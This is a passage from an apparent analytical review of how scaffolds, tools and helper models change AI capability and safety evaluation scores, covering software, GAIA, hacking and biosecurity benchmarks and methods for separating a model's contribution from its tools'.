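The shortcut does not work for ordinary deployments. The hospital administrator's agent has access that the novice lacks, and it may behave well in one scaffold and badly in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that people can put a released model into any number of scaffolds, most of which its developer does not control, so testers can only sample the common ones. The EU code does roughly this by directing companies to the products they plan or know about, which leaves unusual deployments untested.

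Results also go out of date quickly, especially when they are matched to a threat. Once a skilled group publishes its scaffold, novices can use it, so last year's test of a novice may not represent any novice today, even if the model is unchanged. The EU code handles this fairly well because "state-of-the-art" covers new tools without an amendment, whereas a list of named tools would need constant revision.

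Because results go out of date, testers can date each claim, record the full toolchain and repeat the test when the attacker's options change. They can also leave some margin for improvement by estimating what a moderate amount of further work would add, as in METR's guidelines. When a new scaffold becomes public, testers can retest an already available model, changing only the scaffold, to measure how much more dangerous the scaffold has made it.

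## How much scaffolds and tools change the score

Experimenters can measure how much scaffolds and tools change a model's score by keeping the model and tasks the same and varying only the assistance. In published comparisons of this kind, the difference ranges from zero to more than 40 percentage points.

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They used a deliberately simple scaffold with a command shell, Python, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The model solved about 33% of the problems, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the top scaffolds use more computing power and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a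 bug, writing tests and retrying. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore come from advice about this particular kind of problem.

The two figures also come from different teams, and the size of the gap depends on which scaffold is the baseline. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists a score of 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent with added tools. The best scaffold scores only 13 points higher than that.

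### Three scaffolds on general-assistant questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) made a more careful comparison, with its hypotheses and design registered in advance. GAIA questions test general assistants and require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each of three scaffolds. They completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

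The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, carries out the plan with tools, and then checks the answer and can send it back. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt to carry out.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software fault interrupted. The last column compares only the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools.

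| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap with identical tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

Opus had the largest gap, 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 36. This figure depends on how one counts runs that broke off after Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software did not recognise. At Level 2, this happened in 43 of Opus's 258 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater and 53 with planner-then-executor, but none with ReAct. Counting these runs as wrong answers cuts the gap to 14 points, with an interval of 7 to 22. If all 43 interrupted Planner-Actor-Rater runs had succeeded, the gap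 would have been 31 points.

Neither 14 nor 28 is a neutral estimate of the gap. The fault occurred when the software shortened a conversation by removing earlier web addresses, so it probably affected longer runs, which may have involved harder questions. If so, excluding those runs makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are, and the true gap is between the two figures.

A more serious flaw is that ReAct kept its own tools, although the registered design called for the same tools throughout. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. Opus's scores in the two planning scaffolds, which shared a toolset, differed by only 1 point. Much of Opus's 28-point gap could therefore come from the search tool rather than from planning, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The gap still matters to a tester choosing a whole toolchain, whatever its cause, but it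 is much weaker evidence about how to organise the model's work.

### A prediction that failed

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. At Level 1, the three Claude models fitted this prediction after the interrupted runs were excluded: the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The pattern did not hold at Level 2, where the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. A statistical test covering both levels confirmed that scaffolds affect some models more than others. But Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than most of the other models, so Starace rejected the prediction.

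Starace offers two explanations without choosing between them. On hard questions, a poor scaffold may leave more of a capable model's ability unused. Alternatively, the strong models may have scored so well on the easier questions that no scaffold could add much.

The mismatched tools are another possible explanation. With identical tools, the Level 2 gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, the order the prediction implies. Within the Claude family, the evidence against the prediction comes from comparisons with ReAct. Gemini is a partial exception, since its scores in the two planning scaffolds differed by 11 points. The study therefore leaves the prediction open.

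Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model, departing from the registered plan, because its cost varied unpredictably in pilot runs. Someone using these models for a difficult task would normally leave it on. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, in which case the gap would be smaller in ordinary use.

A little evidence suggests that the reasoning setting can change how scaffolds compare. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) switched reasoning off in a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 45 hard software tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line scaffold with only a command line, but rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. The rises are too small to mean much on 45 tasks, but the fall was enough to move mini-SWE-agent from first place to last.

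### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

Unlike the GAIA results, METR's February 2026 comparison found no significant difference between the developers' own scaffolds and general-purpose ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run, and GPT-5 had 16 million.

For Opus, METR compared a simple ReAct loop with Claude Code, which can start helper agents to search files or plan. For GPT-5, the general-purpose scaffold, Triframe, was more elaborate than OpenAI's Codex. Before every action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor and much longer instructions.

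METR's resampling figures, 50.7% for Claude Code and 14.5% for Codex, measure how often each scaffold came out ahead rather than by how much, so they don't rule out a difference that matters in practice. The researcher doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter to a developer whose model was just below a danger threshold.

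The scaffolds did affect how the models failed. In one run in Claude Code, Opus made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them on a script that didn't print the results. METR checked for technical problems in runs with unusually large differences and rescored answers that the scoring software had wrongly rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. Otherwise, a formatting error could have looked like an effect of the scaffold.

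Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most such studies lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on problems from SWE-bench Verified, without internet access. All seven attempted the 45 hardest problems, and four also attempted the other 447.

On the hard tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Someone who reported only one of the Claude Code runs might have ranked the scaffolds by differences that could easily be chance.

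Even a large set of tasks doesn't remove this problem. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first-run scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference when that run is taken alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Small tests can also miss real effects. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Close scores on a dangerous-capability test with a few dozen challenges therefore don't establish that two scaffolds are equivalent.

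Some of the differences in this study seem real, but they depend on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, so 34 runs ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode on the hard tasks, 14 points ahead of its result in mini-SWE-agent, so testing either model alone would have given the wrong idea of which scaffold suits the other.

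### Equal scores at very different costs

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different amounts of computing. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across scaffolds, but one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose. Liu and Han found smaller differences in cost, from under 10% for some models to a factor of three or four for another.

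A cheaper scaffold can make a model more dangerous even if its success rate stays the same, because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time in either of two scaffolds, and one costs a tenth as much per attempt. The money for one attempt in the expensive scaffold buys ten in the cheap one. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true advantage is probably smaller, because real attempts are seldom independent and a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. There is no advantage if the target locks the attacker out after one failure.

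The Princeton experiment by Wei and colleagues mostly measured this kind of help, so its large gain is consistent with the finding that two scaffolds do equally well on a single attempt.

### What an average over models can hide

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026; latest version October), the largest of these studies, measured safety rather than capability. It analysed 60,112 scored evaluations of six models. The models answered benchmark questions directly and in three scaffolds: ReAct; a pair of agents, one of which criticises the other's answer; and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers.

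Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The ReAct and critic scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Much of that loss seems to come from a fault in how map-reduce passed on the questions. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the workers, the copies of the model that handled the parts, almost never received the answer options. Gringras examined 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them, the question entering the scaffold contained recognisable options. Those options appeared in none of the first worker's inputs, 3 of the second worker's 148 and 5 of the third worker's 125. The final step received the whole question again, but it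 had to choose from the options using answers that the workers had written without them.

Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and retested five models on 200 questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for three other models, and none of it for Llama 4. Dropping the options therefore explains much of the loss for some models, but not all of it. The new prompt also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

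The averages also obscure changes in opposite directions. On questions testing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Opus's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These two changes average to a gain of 1 point.

*MedicalHarness*, a 2026 evaluation of models on medical tasks, offers a way to keep such effects visible. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the total variation in scores into four parts:

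total = model + scaffold + interaction + reruns

The scaffold part measures how much each scaffold's average differs from the overall average. The interaction part measures how much each pairing of model and scaffold differs from what the two averages would predict. If a scaffold adds 10 points to one model and takes 10 from another, its average effect is zero and all of the change appears in the interaction. *MedicalHarness* therefore adds the two parts together when it reports how much the scaffold matters. A figure for the average effect alone, like the 0.5%, leaves out the interaction.

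Scaffolds can account for a small share of the variation in safety results and still have a large practical effect. The average safety scores were 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce, so map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer in every 14 than direct answering did. The variance among those four averages is about 0.0009. Each individual answer is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe on average, so the variance of individual answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The differences between scaffolds therefore account for a little under 0.5% of the variation.

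Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. On 100 software problems, scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models, but their three models had similar ability, which kept the variation between models small. Gringras included benchmarks of very different difficulty, which made the benchmark's share of the variation large. Because these shares depend on what else the experimenter varied, differences in percentage points are easier to compare across studies.

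The 60,112 evaluations covered social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and none tested a dangerous capability. The ReAct scaffold had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the question itself, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs for which records exist. Its small average effect is almost no evidence of how much a command shell would improve a model's hacking. The fault in map-reduce is more relevant to capability testers, because a scaffold that drops part of a hacking challenge would also lower the score without making the model less able.

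### One model in five hacking scaffolds

There is less direct evidence on hacking. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench. It solved 15 each in Claude Code and Codex, 10 each in Mistral's coding scaffold and a small scaffold called GCAI, and 7 in CAI, a framework built for cybersecurity, so its success rate ranged from 21% to 45%.

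Every scaffold had the same time limit per challenge, but other limits differed. CAI capped each run at $10 and 100 turns, and its runs cost $727 in total, against $5,122 for Claude Code. Some of CAI's low score may therefore reflect a smaller budget. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, and they were promoting a system that combines several scaffolds. They chose a mid-level model because a leading model would solve the easier challenges in every scaffold and leave less difference to measure. Their 24-point range is probably larger than the range for a leading model on the same challenges.

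Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that combining scaffolds works best, because four scaffolds solved 17 challenges between them and a version in which the scaffolds shared findings solved 19. But the researchers didn't compare these totals with repeated runs of a single scaffold. If reruns change 13% of outcomes, as they did in software repair, about four of the 33 results would change each time, so four runs of Claude Code alone might also have solved 17 challenges between them.

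The two leaders were ordinary coding scaffolds rather than security tools. They beat GCAI even though an automated process had repeatedly rewritten GCAI's code, keeping only changes that improved its performance on Cybench training tasks. This fits the argument in *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) that a coding scaffold can already inspect a website, run commands and revise its approach. Testers should therefore try a coding scaffold with the same model before crediting a high score to a specialised security scaffold.

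### Why the results differ

A scaffold matters most when it controls access to something the task requires. Repairing software mainly requires reading files and running commands, and a capable model can often find another way to do either. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell in another, Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task. GAIA questions often require finding information online, so a less suitable web tool can be much harder to work around.

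Yao and colleagues found a similar contrast in tests of office and software work. On general tasks, Kimi K3 scored between 60.0 and 69.5 out of 100, depending on the scaffold. On tasks that involved images or other non-text material, it scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. There were only 26 of these tasks, and each configuration attempted them once, but the gap is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

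The quality of the weaker scaffold matters just as much. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold solved 19.1% of software tasks with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A comparison that included the minimal version would show a large scaffold effect that a few days of engineering could remove. METR, by contrast, compared scaffolds that experienced teams had already developed and checked, so fewer simple faults remained.

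The larger gaps are informative for a dangerous-capability test because the developer may have used a badly connected scaffold. But they are a poor guide to how much a competent attacker would gain over a competent tester. The smaller gaps are a better guide, though they come mostly from software tasks, and an attacker might have a specialist tool that none of the tested scaffolds included.

### Whether the effects shrink as models improve

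*Cochise* (2026), which describes a reference scaffold for testing network security, raises the possibility that the planning scaffolds now provide will become part of models' own reasoning. Investing in elaborate scaffolds would then help only temporarily.

Results on SWE-bench Verified fit this idea. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that range is probably due to the difference between the two models.

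Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of these problems with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best scaffolds, a gap of 33 points. Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before that date, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, which was far better than they expected. For Cybench they forecast a gap of only 11 points, 55% against 66%, because little work had gone into hacking scaffolds by then.

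In more recent results from Yao and colleagues, the higher a model's average score, the less its score varied between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across ten models. Qwen3.8-27B, a weak model whose scores ranged from 25.9 to 65.1, contributed a lot to this correlation, but it was still −0.67 without that model. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged only about 71 out of 100, so a better scaffold could still have raised its score substantially.

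That pattern holds for average scores, which give partial credit. The share of tasks completed without any error still varied between scaffolds, by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3. Complete success is often the more relevant measure because many attacks succeed only if every step works.

Together, these results suggest that the choice between well-built scaffolds matters less for leading models than it did in 2024, at least in software work. The GAIA results point the other way, but they are weak evidence because the tools were mismatched. A better model still does not make up for every missing tool, because a model that can only write text cannot scan a network or run an exploit, however well it reasons.

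Harder tasks could also widen the gaps again. A scaffold can't add much on tasks that a model nearly always solves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks used to measure its time horizons as nearly saturated, so repeating the Claude Code and Codex comparison with today's models would require longer tasks. Longer tasks would rely more on the parts of a scaffold that manage memory and recover from errors, which short tasks hardly use.

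## Separating the model's contribution from that of its tools

Suppose a model breaks into a test network using a scaffold, a port scanner and a library of known exploits. A company deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know how much the model contributed, and so does a government that could restrict the exploit library instead. Comparing scaffolds can't show this, because every score comes from a model and a scaffold together.

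### Where the model ends

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) identifies a language model with the function at its core, which takes a list of tokens and gives every possible next token a score. To write a sentence, this function needs other software to turn text into tokens and choose the next token from the scores, and how the software does this can affect how well the model performs. No test result is therefore completely unassisted. When testers report a result for "the model alone", they mean the model with a minimum of standard software around it.

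Harding and Sharadin count this software, along with prompts and scaffolds, as background conditions. They too define a capability by whether the model succeeds when it tries, but they only require it to succeed reliably under any one set of conditions. They count a model as trying if its output is best explained by its aiming at the task. They regard the boundary between a model and its conditions as largely a matter of convention, and think that an especially complex scaffold creates a new model.

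Taken literally, this account could imply that a model has any ability its tools supply. Harding and Sharadin deal with part of the problem by ruling out coincidental success. A tester can check for coincidence by changing something the answer depends on and seeing whether the output changes too. If the tester had changed the flag in the challenge that GPT-5 solved from a walkthrough, the copied flag would have been wrong. But an automatic hacking tool would find the new flag, so the tester can't use this check to tell a capable model from a capable tool.

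### Abilities that a task can hide

A low score without tools may understate what a model can do, because tasks often require skills the tester isn't trying to measure. Developmental psychologists call these task demands, and they cause the same problem as access skills in educational testing. For example, Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that naming the capital of Laos from memory is a different test from picking it out of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, although both questions concern the same fact.

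Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, investigated whether such demands hold back weaker models more. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, measuring each ability in a more and a less demanding way. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which sentence it gave the higher probability, which doesn't require it to understand a question about grammar. For reasoning problems, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between fixed options.

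The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This interaction was statistically significant in three of the four areas Hu and Frank tested, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They also tested one model at ten stages of its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding method. The change therefore helped weaker models more. The size of the effect may not carry over to today's leading models, which have had extra training in following instructions. Hu and Frank's models had none, so it is not surprising that they struggled with direct questions.

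Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as proof that a model lacks an ability. They compare the model to a student who can't solve a mathematics problem mentally but solves it immediately with pen and paper. A tight limit on reasoning can hide a model's ability in the same way. They consider a task demand incidental if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested.

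Letting a model run code can remove a difficulty that an evaluation isn't meant to test. Critics of earlier research on analogies had given GPT-4 letter puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet, and it did badly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, suspected that it struggled with counting the letters' positions rather than with the analogies. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to do so, its score rose to about the level of human participants. GPT-4 used the code only to look up the letters' positions and worked out the analogies itself.

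However, Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could reason at length first. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra reasoning. To separate the two effects, they needed a third condition in which GPT-4 could reason at length but not run code.

### Abilities that exist only with tools

Counting letters is clearly separate from seeing an analogy, so a tool can do the counting without supplying the ability being tested. But many tools perform part of that ability, as a network scanner does for a model that can only write text. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review that draws on 164 scholarly works, Jarmak (2026) observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. If an ability belongs to the whole system, the model may not have a separate contribution.

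This reply seems right when the question is whether a system is dangerous. But anyone choosing between restricting the model and restricting a tool still needs to know what happens when the model or the tool is missing. Testers can measure that without deciding which abilities are the model's own.

Testers can also supply the result of a step instead of a tool for doing it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines a model's natural capability at a task as its success rate when the tester supplies nothing, and its intrinsic capability as its success rate when the tester supplies correct answers to the steps the task depends on. In the challenge with the partly encrypted program, the tester would hand over the decrypted code. If success rose from 10% to 80%, decryption was the main obstacle. ABLE, the protein-design benchmark that gives models the correct results of earlier steps, measures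 something close to intrinsic capability. A third measure, resilience capability, is the success rate when the supplied answers are wrong, which is relevant to attackers with unreliable tools.

Such tests show where the difficulty lies, but they don't settle whether decryption is a target skill.

### The four comparisons

To measure what each part contributes, a tester needs scores for the model alone, the model with tools, the tools alone, and a reference model with the same tools. To compare how much the two models gain from the tools, the tester also needs a score for the reference model without them. In the invented example below, each score is the number of hacking tasks solved out of 100. The score for the tools alone comes from an automated pipeline that runs the same scanners and exploits in a fixed order.

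| | Reference model | Tested model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 | 25 | – |
| With tools | 45 | 70 | 30 |

The tools add 25 points to the reference model and 45 to the tested model, so the differential boost is 20. The tested model's lead grows from 5 points without tools to 25 with them, and the growth is exactly the boost:

lead with tools = lead without tools + differential boost

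25 = 5 + 20

This equation is true of any four such scores, so it doesn't explain why the tested model gained more. It does show what a tester would miss by comparing the models only without tools, where they look nearly equal. Different decisions depend on different figures:

| Policy question | Figure |
|---|---|
| Does the model with these tools cross a danger threshold? | 70 |
| How much would keeping the tools from attackers reduce their success? | 70 − 25 = 45 |
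| What does the model add for attackers who have the tools but no model? | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| What does it add for attackers who have the tools and the reference model? | 70 − 45 = 25 |
| Does the model gain more from tools than the reference model does? | 45 − 25 = 20 |

The 40 and the 25 both measure what the model adds, but relative to different alternatives. If anyone can download the reference model, 25 is the better estimate of what releasing the tested model would change. If the reference model is private, attackers can't use it instead, so 40 is better. The 45 is relevant only if somebody can keep the tools from attackers, which is unlikely for free software that thousands of people have already copied.

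There is no obvious way to divide all 70 points between the model and the tools, because some tasks were solved only when the two were combined. Alone, the model solves 25 tasks and the tools solve 30, which is at most 55 different tasks, so at least 15 of the 70 are in this group. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. The model adds 25 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the tools, so its share is 32.5. The tools add 30 if they come first and 45 if they come after the model, so their share is 37.5. The shares add up to 70, but a policymaker can't do much with them, because no actual restriction corresponds to an average of the two orders.

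If each score in the example came from a separate random sample of 100 tasks, the differential boost would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, because it combines the chance variation in four scores. Running every condition on the same tasks usually reduces this margin.

Which model gains more from tools can also depend on the scale used. Suppose tools raise one model's success rate from 50% to 70% and another's from 80% to 95%. The first model gains more percentage points, but its odds of success only slightly more than double, while the second model's odds rise almost fivefold, from 4:1 to 19:1. In the main example, the tested model gains more on either scale.

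The score for the tools alone is usually the hardest to obtain. A command line does nothing until it is given a command, so "tools alone" has to mean the tools with a simple operator, such as a fixed script or a much weaker model. A poor operator makes the tested model's contribution look larger. The fairest choice is the best operator an attacker could have without the tested model.

### Untangling models and scaffolds in existing results

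*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that studies rarely establish directly how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The paper itself varies the two independently on the same tasks, while other researchers have tried to estimate the model's share from existing results.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and calculated the reliability of their rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. A high value means that a ranking would hold up under different but similar test conditions. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. Existing results are therefore a good guide to which pair did best, but often a poor guide to which model would do best with other scaffolds.

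Adding tasks hardly helps. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark still can't exceed

*M* ÷ (*M* + *I* ÷ *n*)

where *M* is the variation between models, *I* is the variation that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If *M* and *I* are equal, the ceiling is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

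*Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It estimates a separate ability for each model from 112 combinations of model and scaffold. These estimates correlated at 0.974 with estimates from runs in a single fixed scaffold. But the two sets of estimates were likely to agree anyway, because the full data included the fixed-scaffold runs and the average model had run in only about three scaffolds. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a model nobody has run in the fixed scaffold.

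When a toolchain has several parts, the value of one can depend on the others and on the model. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, including tool use, planning and memory. On questions that require several facts, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. Adding self-reflection to tool use made the small model worse and the 70-billion-parameter version better, although the second result comes from a single run. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the components other than tool use made almost no difference. A tester who removes one tool and records the drop in score has therefore measured that tool's value only for that model and toolchain, and it may be quite different for others.

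### DRYLAB-Bench

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a biosecurity benchmark that reports results for the same models with and without specialist tools. It gave 15 models 30 hazardous biological design scenarios and scored the designs against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make them. A score of 0 matches the average measured variant, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation more hazardous.

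Each model first proposed designs without tools. It could then consult six specialist programs and revise its designs over up to four rounds. The pooled score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, and 13 of the 15 models improved. The share of designs in the most hazardous tenth rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%. The models reached about three-quarters of the final score without tools, which suggests that restricting only the tools would leave much of this capability in place.

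Two of the models switch places when given tools, a stronger form of the pattern in the invented example. Without tools, Qwen3.8 Max scored 0.401 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.276. With tools, they scored 0.428 and 0.483. Tools raised DeepSeek's score by 0.180 more than Qwen's, turning a deficit of 0.125 into a lead of 0.055. Neither model refused any of the tasks, so refusals can't explain the reversal.

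It is less clear that the tools caused the overall rise, because the models also got more chances to revise. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two with a control in which the models revised over the same number of rounds without tools. On average this added only 0.012, but the change for individual models ranged from −1.19 to +0.61. With 15 models and that much variation, the margin of error on the average is roughly 0.2, larger than the overall rise of 0.116. The control is therefore consistent with revision explaining none or all of the rise. Wang and colleagues consider it too noisy for a reliable comparison and treat it only as a rough bound.

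Two further controls would have helped. The first would give the model tool results from other designs. If the gain remained, the content of the results could hardly have caused it. Wang and colleagues didn't run this control, partly because a model might notice the mismatch and ignore the results. The second would run the tools without a language model. The researchers omitted it because they wanted to measure the risk from a model that can call tools, and regarded a conventional search program as a different system. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves the benchmark without a score for the tools alone.

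Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain, from 0.287 to 0.754, but it refused 87 of its 90 attempts. Its gain is based on three answered attempts, yet it counts as much in the pooled gain as that of a model that answered all 90. Without Claude Fable 5, the pooled gain falls from 0.116 to about 0.091.

Models with lower starting scores tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.42. Wang and colleagues interpret this as weaker models catching up towards a ceiling set by the tools. But gains tend to correlate negatively with starting scores even when the tools help everybody equally. If a model is unlucky in the first test, its starting score is too low. When its luck returns to normal in the second test, it seems to have gained more than it really did. The starting score also appears in the calculation of the gain:

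cov(after − before, before) = cov(after, before) − var(before)

The right-hand side is negative unless the later scores follow the earlier ones very closely or are much more spread out. For example, if both sets of scores are equally spread out and correlate at 0.65, the gain will correlate with the starting score at −0.42, which chance variation alone could produce.

A fairer check is to correlate the gain with the average of the two scores, which removes this bias if the two are equally noisy. For the 15 models in DRYLAB-Bench, the correlation is about +0.17, or about −0.13 without Claude Fable 5. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think tools help weaker models more.

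### Helper models

A helper model makes it harder to attribute results to the tested model because the helper can do the reasoning that the tester wants to measure. The conclusion a tester can draw from a success depends partly on how the helper compares with the tested model.

If the helper is a copy of the tested model, all the thinking comes from that model, and anyone with access to it could run a second copy. Any improvement could come from dividing the work or just from the extra computing. To find out which, the tester can replace the helper with more attempts by a single copy, keeping the total amount of computing the same.

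When the tested model has a weaker helper, such as a cheap model that summarises long files, the tested model will usually account for most of the score. The tester can check this by using the weaker model in both roles. If the score hardly falls, the tested model contributed little. A weaker helper without safeguards may also carry out steps that the tested model refuses. Replacing that helper with a copy of the tested model could then lower the score, even though the copy is more capable.

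Testers are most at risk of crediting a model with its helper's work when the helper is stronger than the model. Suppose the tested model solves 25 of 100 tasks alone and 65 with a stronger helper. The helper solves 60 alone and 62 when paired with a much weaker model. The tested model therefore adds only 5 tasks to the helper's score, 3 more than the weaker model adds. An attacker who has the helper hardly needs the tested model. If attackers can't get the helper, the score of 65 doesn't describe the threat they pose.

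Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, made swaps of this kind systematically. They divided an agent into four roles (planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting) and gave all four to a small default model, Llama 3 8B. They then put the tested model into all 16 combinations of roles and calculated a Shapley value for each role. The four values add up to the difference in performance between an agent running entirely on the tested model and one running entirely on the default.

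This shows in which roles the tested model performs better than the default model, but the result depends on which default is chosen. A value near zero for planning could mean that the tested model plans badly, or that Llama 3 8B already plans well enough for these tasks. The number of combinations also doubles with every extra role. A tester with a team of ten models would need to run 1,024 combinations, so it makes sense to start by replacing the strongest helper.

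### Access to a tool and use of it

A model doesn't always use the tools it has. In DRYLAB-Bench, the models requested no tool before their first revision in 372 of 861 runs, although they had seen a preview of all six tools' results. A score "with tools" therefore measures the effect of access to them, which may be smaller than the effect of using them.

Comparing runs in which a model called a tool with runs in which it didn't won't measure the effect of using the tool, because models may call tools mainly on hard tasks, which would make a useful tool look harmful. If access affects the score only through use, the tester can divide the gain from access by the share of tasks on which the model used the tool. For example, if access raises success from 25% to 40% and the model calls the tool on half of the tasks, the average gain on those tasks is 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30 percentage points. This calculation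 would be wrong for DRYLAB-Bench, because the preview could have influenced models that requested nothing.

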